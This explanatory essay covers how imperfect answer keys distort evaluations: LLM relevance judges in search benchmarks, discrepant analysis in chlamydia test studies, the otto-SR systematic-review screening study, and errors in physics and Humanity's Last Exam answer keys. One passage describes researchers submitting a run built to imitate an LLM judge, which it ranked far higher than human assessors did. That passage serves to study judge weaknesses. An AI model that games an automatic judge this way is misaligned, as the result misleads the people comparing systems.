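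To illustrate the effect, Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers as the key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They compared Claude Sonnet with imaginary versions of it, made by correcting some of its wrong answers. GPT-4 was right 84% of the time, but its key ranked these models in reverse order of accuracy. In a more realistic test, they used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which had 79% accuracy, to score the ten best models on a public leaderboard. The ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

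The same reasoning applies to gaps in a pool. A relevant document outside the pool is an error in the key, and a system that fails to find it makes the same error. If only the new system finds the document, the older systems gain an advantage. The exact numbers don't carry over to search, where a document's position matters, or to questions with several possible answers, where two wrong answers may differ. But the same problem can arise with any fixed key, including the faulty answers in some science benchmarks.

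### Do judges and search systems share their errors?

Whether an LLM judge is safe to use therefore depends less on how often it is wrong than on whether the tested systems are wrong in the same places. Balog and colleagues looked for this with the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. They took BM25's top 100 passages for each query and had several rankers based on language models reorder them. They also made artificial rankings from the human labels, one in the ideal order and others with deliberate mistakes. They left out passages that no assessor had judged and scored everything by nDCG@10, first with the human labels and then with labels from versions of Google's Gemini. These are some of the results for 2019:

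| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal order by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Ideal order with the first two and last two results exchanged | 0.713 | 0.783 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as ranker | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL, the weakest LLM ranker by human labels | 0.673 | 0.881 |
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |

Even the weakest LLM ranker scored higher than the ideal ranking under Gemini's labels. Balog and colleagues call this a bias towards LLM-based rankers. A bias towards machine-written text doesn't explain it, because the judge's scores did not change significantly when the researchers replaced the passages with versions that Gemini had rewritten.

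The experiment shows that the judge and the rankers agree with each other about passages where they disagree with the assessors, but it can't show who was right. The ideal ranking is ideal only according to the human labels, and by Soboroff's theorem a ranker that improved on those labels would score below it. Someone would have to re-judge the disputed passages to find out how much of the gap comes from bias and how much from correcting the human labels.

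Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, provide clearer evidence, because they changed the systems and kept both sets of labels. They reordered each run from the 2024 TREC study by UMBRELA's labels. The human scores consistently improved, so UMBRELA is a good ranker, but it became much less useful as a judge. Twelve of the reordered runs scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels and between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human labels. Among the top 60 runs, tau between the two rankings was 0.63, compared with about 0.85 before the reordering. Among the top five it was −0.40, which means that seven of the ten pairs were in the opposite order.

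Clarke's group at the University of Waterloo had tried something similar in the actual evaluation. To see whether a run could mislead an automatic judge, the group collected the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o judge them and submitted the result. The run ranked 5th by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by the human labels. The group's instructions to GPT-4o differed from UMBRELA's, so a developer could gain from imitating the judge without knowing exactly how it works.

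Clarke and Dietz also re-examined the tau of 0.89. The comparison included some very weak runs, which any method can tell from strong ones. Among the top 20 runs tau was 0.51, so the human and automatic labels ranked about a quarter of the pairs of runs in opposite orders. Researchers testing a new method care most about these comparisons. Some of the disagreement is probably chance, since people judged only 27 queries and the best runs have similar scores. Two human assessors would also agree less about the top 20 than about the whole field, but Clarke and Dietz don't report how much less.

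Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with GPT-4's labels for the Deep Learning tracks from 2019 to 2023. When runs were ranked by nDCG, tau with the human ranking was between 0.80 and 0.90, but measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking mostly gave lower values. Some runs fell by up to 50 places. With equal numbers of topics, GPT-4's labels also showed significant differences in 36% to 67% of the pairs of runs that the human labels could not separate, depending on the year.

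These figures probably overstate the judge's errors. GPT-4 labelled only topics that the assessors had not, so the two rankings came from different topics as well as different judges. A run could drop many places because it was worse on the topics GPT-4 labelled. The study is reasonable evidence that single runs can move many places even when tau is high, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 caused those moves.

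Studies also commonly find that models are more generous than people. UMBRELA was more lenient than NIST's assessors in the 2024 study. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With yes-or-no labels, the models rated 19% to 45% of passages too high, depending on the model and the year's queries, and 2% to 11% too low. Their confidence was almost as high for wrong labels as for right ones, so it did not help identify the mistakes. When the models had to choose the better of two passages, changing the order of the passages made them contradict themselves in 24% to 45% of cases. Results from such small models are weak evidence about the best current judges.

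Generous grading does less harm if every system benefits equally. But Yu and colleagues found that their models gave shortened passages lower grades than the originals, even when the meaning was the same. A system that tends to return long passages would therefore gain. Soboroff describes another study in which models wrongly accepted passages that contained words from the query. A judge with that weakness would repeat the title-word bias of the AQUAINT pool.

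### Rankers that score as well as people

If people read a query differently, even a very good judge of relevance will score below 1 on someone else's answer key. Parry and colleagues measured this gap when they re-judged documents from the 2019 Deep Learning track. They treated the new annotators as a search system, ranking the documents by the annotators' average grades and scoring that ranking against the official labels. Its nDCG@10 was 0.81.

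The queries in this track don't come with a description of what the searcher wanted, so annotators could disagree. The query "dog day afternoon meaning" could refer to a phrase or to the film of that name. On a query about whether Charles de Gaulle airport is in Paris, one annotator accepted passages that merely placed the airport near the city, while another rejected most passages without travel details.

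Some rankers had already come close to this level. With a good first search, RankZephyr and RankGPT, both based on language models, scored between 0.78 and 0.80. Parry and colleagues knew of no system above 0.81 and suggested that any future system that passed it might owe its score to the official assessors' particular opinions. Such a score corresponds to one above 1 − e in the yes-or-no case, which a system can reach only by sharing the key's errors. Parry and colleagues concluded that a test collection can expire, because once rankers score as well as people, a higher score no longer shows that one ranker is better than another.

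The value of 0.81 is a rough guide, not a hard limit. It comes from eight academics and 43 queries, and annotators from outside the United States had trouble with the queries about American subjects. A system that understood those queries better could legitimately score higher. The annotators still did better than the rankers at placing relevant documents in the first 100 results (86% of them, compared with 67% for the best rankers), but they had the advantage of sorting documents already in the pool.

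### How many human labels a judge can save

Evaluators can correct a judge's bias with human labels for a small random sample of each system's answers. They take the judge's average score on a large set, then add the average human score minus the average judge score on the small sample. Suppose the judge gives the two systems from the earlier example 88.4% and 94%. On the sample, the human scores average 9.6 points higher than the judge's for the first system and 2 points lower for the second. The corrected scores are 98% and 92%, which puts the better system ahead again.

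The correction removes the bias but depends on the small sample, so chance differences in that sample limit its precision. Dorner and colleagues worked out how many human labels the judge can save. The answer depends on ρ, the correlation between the human score and the judge's score across a system's answers. Even with unlimited judge labels, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels by more than this factor:

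- Largest saving = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's scores match the human scores at least half the time but no more often than the tested system is right. Using the judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed, so a comparison that needs 1,000 labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with one.

The actual saving can be much smaller. For the two systems in the example, ρ² is about 0.12 and 0.06, so evaluators would still need about 880 and 940 of every 1,000 human labels. In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that yes-or-no scores from a judge almost never saved more than half the labels, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little.

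A judge that agrees closely with people can still rank systems in the wrong order. If it matches the human scores on 90% of each system's answers, its mistakes could all favour one system and all count against the other, which could reverse their order even if their true scores differed by almost 20 points. The best models often differ by only a few points, so agreement would have to exceed 99% on each of them to guarantee the right order. The judge's bias may also differ from one system to the next, so each new system needs its own human labels.

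According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rules of thumb, such as combining the results of several prompts. Correcting for a judge's known preference can also make an evaluation worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines corrections for answer length. They helped on a benchmark where length was unrelated to quality, but on a set of summaries where people also gave longer ones higher scores, removing the effect of length made it harder to identify the best summaries.

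Dorner and colleagues' limit applies to any imperfect judge, including crowdworkers less accurate than the system they are scoring. The limit assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If checking is much easier, or if evaluators have enough data to train a specialised judge, the judge can be more accurate than the best system and save more human labels. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could reduce the human labels needed by up to a factor of four.

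## Chlamydia tests more sensitive than the culture they were checked against

In the 1990s, medical researchers had to evaluate new tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted bacterial infection. The tests were better than the accepted reference, culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria from a patient's sample. Culture can fail when the sample contains few live bacteria. The new tests, mainly the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) and the ligase chain reaction (LCR), copy a stretch of the bacterium's DNA until there is enough to detect. They found infections that culture missed, and studies that used culture as the reference counted these results as false positives.

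Two measures describe how accurate a test is:

- Sensitivity = (infected people who test positive) / (all infected people)
- Specificity = (uninfected people who test negative) / (all uninfected people)

Sensitivity is the same as recall. If culture misses an infection, the patient is counted as uninfected, and a new test that detects the infection has a lower measured specificity.

### Retesting the disagreements

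Many researchers dealt with this through discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution. They gave every patient both the new test and the reference test, then used a third test, the resolver, on patients whose results disagreed. If the resolver agreed with the new test, they changed the patient's reference result and recalculated the scores. Where the first two tests agreed, they assumed both were right.

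*Use of ligase chain reaction for laboratory identification of Chlamydia trachomatis* (2002) reports scores from before and after disputed samples were retested, for 538 young women at two hospital clinics. The reference combined culture with a fluorescent antibody stain and identified 62 infections, of which LCR detected 61. LCR was also positive for 17 of the other 476 women, so its specificity was 96.4%. The researchers then tested the disputed samples for a different stretch of the bacterium's DNA, which added nine women to the infected group. Specificity rose to 99.6%, and sensitivity rose from 98.4% to 98.6%.

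The final specificity was 459 out of 461, so only two of the 17 women still counted as false positives. Nine had moved to the infected group, and the remaining six are missing from both totals. If those six had counted as false positives, specificity would have been 98.3%.

The measured accuracy of a PCR test for chlamydia improved in a similar way in *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* (2010). Specificity rose from 88.6% to 93.6%, sensitivity from 93.6% to 94.5%, and the share of positive results counted as correct from 71.0% to 84.3%.

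Some of this improvement was probably warranted, because culture misses infections. But discrepant analysis tends to raise a test's scores whether or not the increase is warranted.

### What the retest leaves out

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are infected. Culture detects 70 of them and has no false positives. A new test has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and its errors are independent of culture's.

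| | Culture positive | Culture negative |
|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 63 infected | 27 infected, 18 uninfected |
| New test negative | 7 infected | 3 infected, 882 uninfected |

The new test alone is positive for 45 people. Its scores depend on how the researchers treat them:

| Reference | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True infection status | 90/100 = 90.0% | 882/900 = 98.0% |
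| Culture | 63/70 = 90.0% | 885/930 = 95.2% |
| Culture, corrected by a perfect retest of the 45 | 90/97 = 92.8% | 885/903 = 98.0% |
| The same, but the retest also confirms 9 of the 18 false positives | 99/106 = 93.4% | 885/894 = 99.0% |
| Culture, corrected by a coin toss that confirms 23 of the 45 | 86/93 = 92.5% | 885/907 = 97.6% |

The perfect retest restores the correct specificity but makes sensitivity too high. It adds 27 people to the infected group, all of whom the new test detected, because only people who had tested positive on it were retested. The three infected people whom both tests missed stay in the uninfected group. Retesting the seven people whom only culture detected would change nothing, since they are infected.

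An imperfect retest can also inflate the specificity estimate. A retest that detects the same bacterium's DNA may repeat the new test's mistakes, for example if a sample was contaminated. In the example, wrongly confirming half of the false positives cuts the apparent false positive rate from 2% to 1%. This matters in screening because most people screened are uninfected. If 100 of 10,000 people are infected, the actual 2% rate produces 198 false positives, but the apparent 1% rate would predict only 99.

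The coin toss contains no information about infection, yet it improves both scores almost as much as the perfect retest does. To see why, write a for the number of people positive on both tests, b for those positive only on the new test, c for those positive only on the reference and d for those negative on both. If a retest of the b group confirms k people, the scores change as follows:

- Sensitivity goes from a/(a + c) to (a + k)/(a + c + k)
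- Specificity goes from d/(b + d) to d/(b + d − k)

Neither score can fall, whatever the value of k, because rechecking only a system's apparent errors can turn errors into successes but not the reverse. The same is true of science benchmarks if experts recheck the answer key only where a model disagreed with it.

Rechecking every system's apparent errors in the same way doesn't make the comparison fair, because a worse system has more of them. If the new test's specificity were only 90%, 117 people would test positive on it alone. If a coin toss confirmed 58 of those positives, the test's apparent specificity would rise by 5.8 points, from 87.4% to 93.2%. The better test gained only 2.4 points from its coin toss.

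### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, criticised researchers for using the method to evaluate LCR and PCR tests for chlamydia. Hadgu argued that it makes estimates of sensitivity and specificity too high even if the resolver is perfect. W. C. Miller published another critique in 1998, subtitled "When two wrongs don't make a right."

Defenders replied that the method's specificity estimates were typically less biased than those based on culture, and that the remaining bias was barely appreciable. Hadgu's *Discrepant analysis* (1999) disputed both claims. If the resolver is perfect, the example supports the defenders, because the method's specificity estimate is less than 0.01 points too high, while the estimate based on culture is 2.8 points too low. But their argument doesn't address the bias in the sensitivity estimate. It also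 depends on the quality of the resolver, and a perfect one was rarely available.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews diagnostic tests before they go on sale, agreed with the critics. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution." In the guidance's example, 51 of 220 people have the disease. The new test detects 44 of the 51, a sensitivity of 86.3%, and agrees with an imperfect comparison test on 95.9% of the 220 people. After a perfect resolver settles the nine disagreements, apparent agreement rises to 99.5%. Sensitivity calculated from the revised table would be 45 of 46, or 97.8%.

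That is 11.5 points too high, compared with 2.8 points in the chlamydia example, because the two tests in the FDA's example tend to miss the same people. The new test misses seven people with the disease, and the comparison test misses six of them. If the tests' errors were independent, the comparison test would miss only one or two of the seven.

According to FDA, retesting the disagreements can still show which test is right more often, but not by how much, if the resolver is itself an accepted reference standard. In the chlamydia example, the new test is right in 27 of the 52 disagreements and culture in 25. FDA recommends that developers report the resolver's findings separately and leave the original table unchanged. If the comparison test isn't an accepted standard, FDA also recommends replacing "sensitivity" and "specificity" with "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent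 agreement."

*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* follows this advice for a test of fluid from infected joints. The researchers investigated the disagreements and described what they found, but did not recalculate the scores. Other studies still recalculate them. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test*, a 2022 evaluation of a DNA test for chlamydia and gonorrhoea, reports a sensitivity of 100.0% for chlamydia in urine "after discrepant resolution." Recalculated scores also affect later summaries of the evidence. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a 2019 systematic review, warns that discrepant analysis may have made the published estimates for such tests too high.

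### Composite references

One remedy is to combine several imperfect tests into a composite reference standard. Researchers fix the rule for combining them in advance, and the rule can't use the result of the test under evaluation. For infection with the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, the FDA mentions combinations of culture, tissue examination and a test for the enzyme urease.

Suppose everyone in the chlamydia example also takes an additional test that detects 80% of infections, has no false positives and makes its errors independently of the other tests. The researchers count anyone positive on either culture or the additional test as infected. This combined reference detects 94 of the 100 infections. Measured against it, the new test has an expected sensitivity of 90%, which is correct, and an expected specificity of 97.4%, which is slightly too low. Neither score is inflated,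 because the new test did not affect who counted as infected.

False positives in the composite can cause a larger error. If the additional test is 98% specific, it wrongly adds 18 people to the infected group, nearly all of whom correctly test negative on the new test. The new test's apparent sensitivity then falls to 76%. Researchers could require two positive results instead of one, but the composite would then miss more infections. A composite also doesn't help much if its tests all miss the same infections as the new test.

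### Latent class models

A latent class model treats infection as an unknown and estimates it from the pattern of results on several tests. No single test serves as the reference. In the simplest version, the tests make their errors independently once we know whether a person is infected. With three tests, the chance of being positive on the first two and negative on the third is:

P(+, +, −) = p × s₁ × s₂ × (1 − s₃) + (1 − p) × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × c₃

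Here p is the share of people infected, and s and c are the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Three tests can produce eight patterns of results. The shares of people with each pattern add up to 1, so only seven are independent, just enough to estimate the model's seven unknowns.

Pepe and Janes derived the estimates for three tests in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) and concluded that they "clearly have no basis" when the assumption of independence fails. The assumption will often fail, because developers frequently design a new test to detect the same substance as the old one, as FDA's draft of the guidance (2003) points out.

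Hadgu later helped develop a less restrictive model, presented in Dendukuri, Hadgu and Wang's *Modeling Conditional Dependence Between Diagnostic Tests Due To Multiple Latent Variables*, that allows tests based on the same biology to make related errors. Kadane (2026), in *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests*, applied a similar idea to their data on 3,551 patients who each took four chlamydia tests. In Kadane's model, LCR and PCR could share errors, but culture and a DNA probe had to be independent of them and of each other.

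The table compares the model's estimates of sensitivity with those from two simple rules applied to the same patients. The first rule counts a patient as infected if at least two of the four tests are positive. The second leaves out the test under evaluation and requires two positives among the other three.

| Test | Two of four tests positive | Two of the other three positive | Kadane's model |
|---|---|---|---|
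| LCR | 90.2% | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| PCR | 85.3% | 82.4% | 81.3% |
| DNA probe | 70.3% | 68.9% | 80.6% |
| Culture | 82.6% | 80.9% | 95.4% |

Every test scores higher under the first rule than under the second because, under the first rule, its own result helps decide who counts as infected. The choice between a rule and the model matters much more, since LCR scores well above culture under both rules but well below it under the model.

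The difference comes mainly from 59 patients who were positive on LCR and PCR but negative on the other two tests. The first rule counts them all as infected, and so counts 59 missed infections against culture. The model's specificity estimates imply that it classifies nearly all of them as uninfected, with false positives on both LCR and PCR. Without these 59 patients, culture's sensitivity under the first rule would be 96.6% and LCR's would be 88.5%.

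These data can't settle which interpretation is right. Contamination could have made both DNA tests positive in uninfected patients, or the 59 patients could have had infections with too few bacteria for either culture or the DNA probe to detect. In the second case, culture and the probe would tend to miss the same patients, contrary to the model's assumption. Kadane takes the close match with the earlier model's results as support for both models, but the support is weak because both use the same patients and group the tests in the same way. Kadane also acknowledges that the choice of groups is critical and that a different choice could change the results considerably. The FDA recommends reporting the range of results from several models, since models that fit the data equally well can give very different estimates.

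### Retesting a sample of the agreements

If an accurate but expensive test exists, researchers can use it on all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. They scale up the errors found in the sample to estimate the total among all the agreements. Unlike discrepant analysis, this can lower a test's score as well as raise it. Researchers can correct an LLM judge in a similar way, using human labels on a random sample of answers.

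In the chlamydia example, three of the 885 people who were negative on both tests are infected. Suppose the researchers retest a random fifth (177) of this group, along with everyone outside it. About half the time, the sample will include none of the three, and estimated sensitivity will be 92.8%, the same as with discrepant analysis. If it includes one, that person counts as five, and the estimate falls to 88.2%. If it includes two, the estimate is 84.1%. The method is right on average, but a single sample can be several points off when both tests rarely miss the same infected person. FDA's 2003 draft warns that the sample may have to be so large that it would be simpler to give everyone the accurate test from the start.

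## Medical literature searches that found studies the reviewers missed

A systematic review gathers all the studies that answer a medical question and, where possible, pools their results. The reviewers first write eligibility criteria, such as the type of patient, the treatment and the study design. They then search several databases, delete duplicates and screen the remaining articles, first by title and abstract and then by full text. Cochrane, which publishes particularly rigorous reviews, recommends that two people screen the articles independently, according to *Streamlining Systematic Reviews* (2024). The studies the reviewers accept make up the review's list of included studies.

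Researchers who test automated screening usually take this list as the reference. They give a system the same search results and count its decisions as correct if they match the reviewers'. Unlike a pool, the list includes a decision on every article the search retrieved. But reviewers reject many articles after a quick reading of the abstract, and nobody screens the articles the search failed to retrieve. *The emergence of Large Language Models (LLM) as a tool* (2024) cites estimates that two reviewers miss up to 3% of relevant articles and a single reviewer up to 13%. In *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* (2025), Cochrane's standard search for randomised trials also missed one article, which a GPT model found by reading every title and abstract in the database.

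Studies that reviewers miss can make even a perfect score misleading. In *Streamlining Systematic Reviews*, a language model cut 14,439 articles to 78 without losing any that counted as relevant. Its precision was 25.6%, so 20 of the 78 counted as relevant. If the model had rejected an eligible article that the human reviewers had overlooked, its sensitivity would still have been 100%.

Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, argue that missing a relevant study is much worse than keeping an irrelevant one, which only takes the reviewers some time. They suggest counting each missed study as ten false positives. This weighting makes gaps in the reference list more harmful. A system that finds an eligible study missing from the list loses one point when it should lose none, and a system that rejects the study loses none when it should lose ten. Madeyski and colleagues call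 for research into how many studies the usual two-reviewer process misses.

### The otto-SR study

In June 2025 Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto, and colleagues posted *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint about a system called otto-SR. According to otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the system uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to convert articles from PDF into structured text, GPT-4.1 to screen abstracts and full texts, and o3-mini-high to extract the data needed to pool the results.

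Cao and colleagues first tested screening on 32,357 citations from five published reviews, using the original reviewers' final decisions as the reference. Graduate-level researchers did the same task for comparison. A second test covered data extraction, with 4,495 data points from seven reviews.

| Measure | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, sensitivity | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening, specificity | 97.9% | 98.1% |
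| Data extraction, accuracy | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The team first corrected the reference for data extraction through blinded adjudication of the original reviewers' data, but it used the original screening decisions unchanged.

The new human team did not select 18% of the studies that the original reviewers had included. Some of these omissions were probably oversights, and others probably came from reading the criteria differently. If the new team's list had been the reference, the original reviewers would probably have scored lower for the same reasons. The human comparison is useful because, without it, the original reviewers would have a sensitivity of 100% by definition. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2024) also recommends comparing models with independent researchers who repeat the screening.

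### Fifty or more studies outside the original lists

The team then ran otto-SR on 12 reviews from one issue of Cochrane's database, which together had 146,276 citations. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers had included 64. It wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review (interquartile range 0 to 0.25).

At least 50 of the 114 studies must be new, because the original reviews included only 64. The actual number is probably a little higher, since otto-SR seems to have missed some of those 64. The upper quartile for wrong exclusions per review was 0.25 across 12 reviews, which means that three reviews had at least one if the quartile was calculated with the interpolation that most statistical software uses. According to a 2025 web page promoting the preprint, otto-SR found 54 additional studies and all 64 original ones, which would make 118 rather than 114. The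 total would be 114 if it found 60 of the original studies and 54 others.

On that reading, and assuming that all 64 original studies were eligible, these are the scores before and after people judged the extra studies:

| | Recall, original lists | Precision, original lists | Recall, after judging | Precision, after judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 60/64 = 93.8% | 60/114 = 52.6% | 114/118 = 96.6% | 114/114 = 100% |
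| Original reviewers | 64/64 = 100% | 64/64 = 100% | 64/118 = 54.2% | 64/64 = 100% |

If the original lists had been treated as final, almost half of the eligible studies otto-SR found would have counted as errors. Its precision after judging is 100% only because the count of 114 studies excludes any that the human judges rejected.

Counting 54 correct answers as false positives among about 146,000 citations lowers specificity by less than 0.04 percentage points. The exact figure would differ somewhat because reviews count studies, and several articles may report the same study, as Li, Higgins and Deeks explain in *Chapter 5* of Cochrane's handbook. Even so, a screening test that reports only sensitivity and specificity, like the one on the five reviews, could easily hide many missing studies.

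### How people judged the extra studies

Two people reviewed every discrepancy between otto-SR and the Cochrane reviews. Cao and colleagues describe the adjudication of the extracted data as blinded, but they don't say in their abstract that the review of discrepancies was blinded too. Many of these decisions require judgment, and people who know that the system accepted a study and the original reviewers did not may favor one side. Mixing the disputed studies with undisputed ones and hiding both decisions would reduce this risk.

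The discrepancies included studies that otto-SR had rejected and the original reviewers had accepted, so the team could count wrong exclusions. They did not include articles that both had rejected. Leaving those out makes the system's recall look too high, as with the chlamydia retests.

The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many eligible studies both otto-SR and the reviewers missed. If otto-SR missed 4 of the 64 studies the reviewers found, and the same share of the eligible studies they didn't find, then about four eligible studies are on neither list. The true number could well be higher, because an abstract that omits important details can mislead both people and models.

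A random sample of 1,000 shared rejections would have less than a 3% chance of including at least one of four missing studies. Rechecking borderline cases, such as articles that one side rejected only after reading the full text, would make more sense.

### Overlooked, newer or open to interpretation

The original reviewers may have overlooked an extra study, but it may also have appeared after their search, or they may have interpreted the criteria differently. Cao and colleagues set out to update the reviews as well as reproduce them, so some of the extra studies could be newer. *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature* cites an estimate that 23% of reviews become outdated within two years because they lack new evidence.

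The first version of the preprint's abstract reported a median of 2.0 eligible studies per review (interquartile range 1 to 6.5) that were "likely missed by the original authors." The later version gives only the totals of 114 and 64 and doesn't attribute the difference to oversights.

A rough calculation from the earlier median and quartiles, using the same interpolation as before, gives a total of at least 39 such studies across the 12 reviews, with at least eight in each of three reviews. If these studies are among the 54, the team originally thought that the reviewers had missed most of the extra studies.

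That is hard to reconcile with the estimate that two reviewers miss up to 3% of relevant articles, which would mean about two missing studies for the 64 included. The new human team's sensitivity of 81.7% suggests that the estimate may be far too low. But different readings of the criteria could also explain many of the extra studies. Lapses of attention would tend to produce a few missing studies in many reviews, while a narrower reading of one criterion could exclude eight at once. The clustering is only weak evidence for different readings, though, because large reviews have more studies to miss.

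*PARIS* (2026) reports that when 18 language models screened studies for three reviews, the results depended strongly on how the researchers had worded the eligibility criteria. The original Cochrane reviewers could settle many of the disputed cases by explaining what they had meant by the criteria. Their answers would also show which studies they had overlooked and which they had deliberately left out.

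### Changes in the pooled results

When Cao and colleagues pooled the results again, two reviews gained a statistically significant effect and one lost it. Human reviewers had checked the studies and data first, so these results reflect their work as well as otto-SR's.

Adding missed studies can make a result significant even if the estimated effect stays the same. Suppose a review includes five equally large trials, each with an estimated effect of −0.2 and a standard error of 0.25. Pooling them gives a standard error of 0.25/√5, or 0.112, and a 95% confidence interval of −0.42 to 0.02. This includes zero, so the effect isn't significant. Adding four missed trials with the same estimate and standard error reduces the pooled standard error to 0.083 and narrows the interval to −0.36 to −0.04, so the effect becomes significant. The original five trials gave the same estimate but too little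 evidence to rule out no effect.

The extra studies may not be the only cause of the three changes. otto-SR also extracted the data again, and its figures could differ from those in the original reviews even for the same studies. To measure the effect of the extra studies, the team would have to pool the original 64 studies using otto-SR's data, then add the extra ones.

### Criticism and later tests

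Justin Clark of Bond University objected that otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review," according to a *Nature* article that Price (2025) excerpts. Clark pointed out that it doesn't design the review, search for studies, assess their risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. Because it doesn't search, it can only find studies missing from the original lists if somebody's search has already retrieved them.

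The later version of the preprint addresses part of this criticism by testing risk-of-bias assessment on 345 studies. It also drops the first version's claim of "superhuman performance," although Cao's conference abstract of May 2026 repeats it. That abstract equates the system's two days of work on the Cochrane reviews with about 12 work-years. As *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2026) notes, this assumes that each review takes a year, and that year includes many tasks that otto-SR doesn't do.

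Language models may have seen published reviews in training, a concern Madeyski and colleagues raise about screening tests in general. This could have helped otto-SR recognise studies on the original lists, but it less easily explains why the system found eligible studies that were not on them.

Outside researchers have had little opportunity to repeat the study. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, notes that the developers had not publicly released the tool as of 2026, so the page's compiler could not assess it.

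Other evidence is less favourable to automated screening, but doesn't test the same thing. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (2026) cites one earlier evaluation and concludes that language models can't yet search or screen reliably enough on their own. *AI-Assisted Systematic Review* (2026) tested GPT-5 Thinking on 25 Cochrane reviews and concluded that people still need to check every abstract. GPT-5 ranked the abstracts by how likely the reviewers were to include them, whereas otto-SR also reads full texts and makes a final decision.

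In the GPT-5 test, the model counted as highly useful for a review only if it placed every included study in the top 500 abstracts or the top 15%. The published lists served as the reference, so a single study that the reviewers had included by mistake could make the model fail. Eligible studies missing from the list could also hurt its result, because ranking them highly would push the listed studies down.

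## Science and mathematics questions where the answer key was wrong or absent

Most tests of scientific and mathematical ability score a language model against a key with one fixed answer per question. Experts usually write these keys, and they sometimes make mistakes. Those mistakes hardly mattered when models failed most of the questions, but they can now account for most of the best models' apparent errors.

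### Physicists who corrected their own solutions

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. Many contributors changed the conditions of a problem they had already published, for example by moving a black hole calculation from five dimensions to four, so that nobody could look up the answer. The researchers also turned symbolic answers into numbers by fixing the values of the variables, because numbers are easier to compare with a key and hard to guess.

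OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 final answers right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. The researchers had at first marked Astra wrong on several more problems, but when they rechecked these problems with the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the contributors corrected the errors, Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases.

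Chandra and colleagues mention "several" such cases but give no score from before the corrections. Each problem is worth 2 percentage points, so if there were four cases, Astra's first score would have been 90% instead of 98%. They describe rechecking only answers that disagreed with the key, which, as with the chlamydia retests, can't lower a score. An agent is unlikely to match a wrong number by chance, but it could make the same mistake as the expert, since both might rely on the same faulty formula in a published paper and some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

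The researchers found that two questions did not specify a convention, so they widened the answer key to accept the conventions used in the agents' answers. Because of this small-scale pool bias, a later agent that uses another valid convention could still lose the point.

The only problem Astra missed asks for a differential equation whose solution matches a plotted curve. No agent solved it, and the researchers admit that the intended solution plays on the wording of the question. An evaluator could grade such a problem by solving the agent's equation and comparing the result with the curve, which would also credit a valid equation that the question's author had not thought of.

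### Error rates in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for literature research, used one of its agents and independent experts to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions that have no images. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's makers then ran their own checks and arrived at an error rate of 18%.

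Ríos traces the errors to the makers' decision to keep only questions that leading models got wrong. Suppose authors submit 100 questions, five of them with a wrong key, and the models answer 80% of questions correctly. The models match the key on 76 of the 95 sound questions, so the filter removes those and keeps 19. It also keeps all five faulty questions, because models rarely give the same wrong answer as the key. The error rate rises from 5% to 5 in 24, or 21%. With models that answer 90% correctly, it would be about 34%.

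Human review could have caught many of these errors, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

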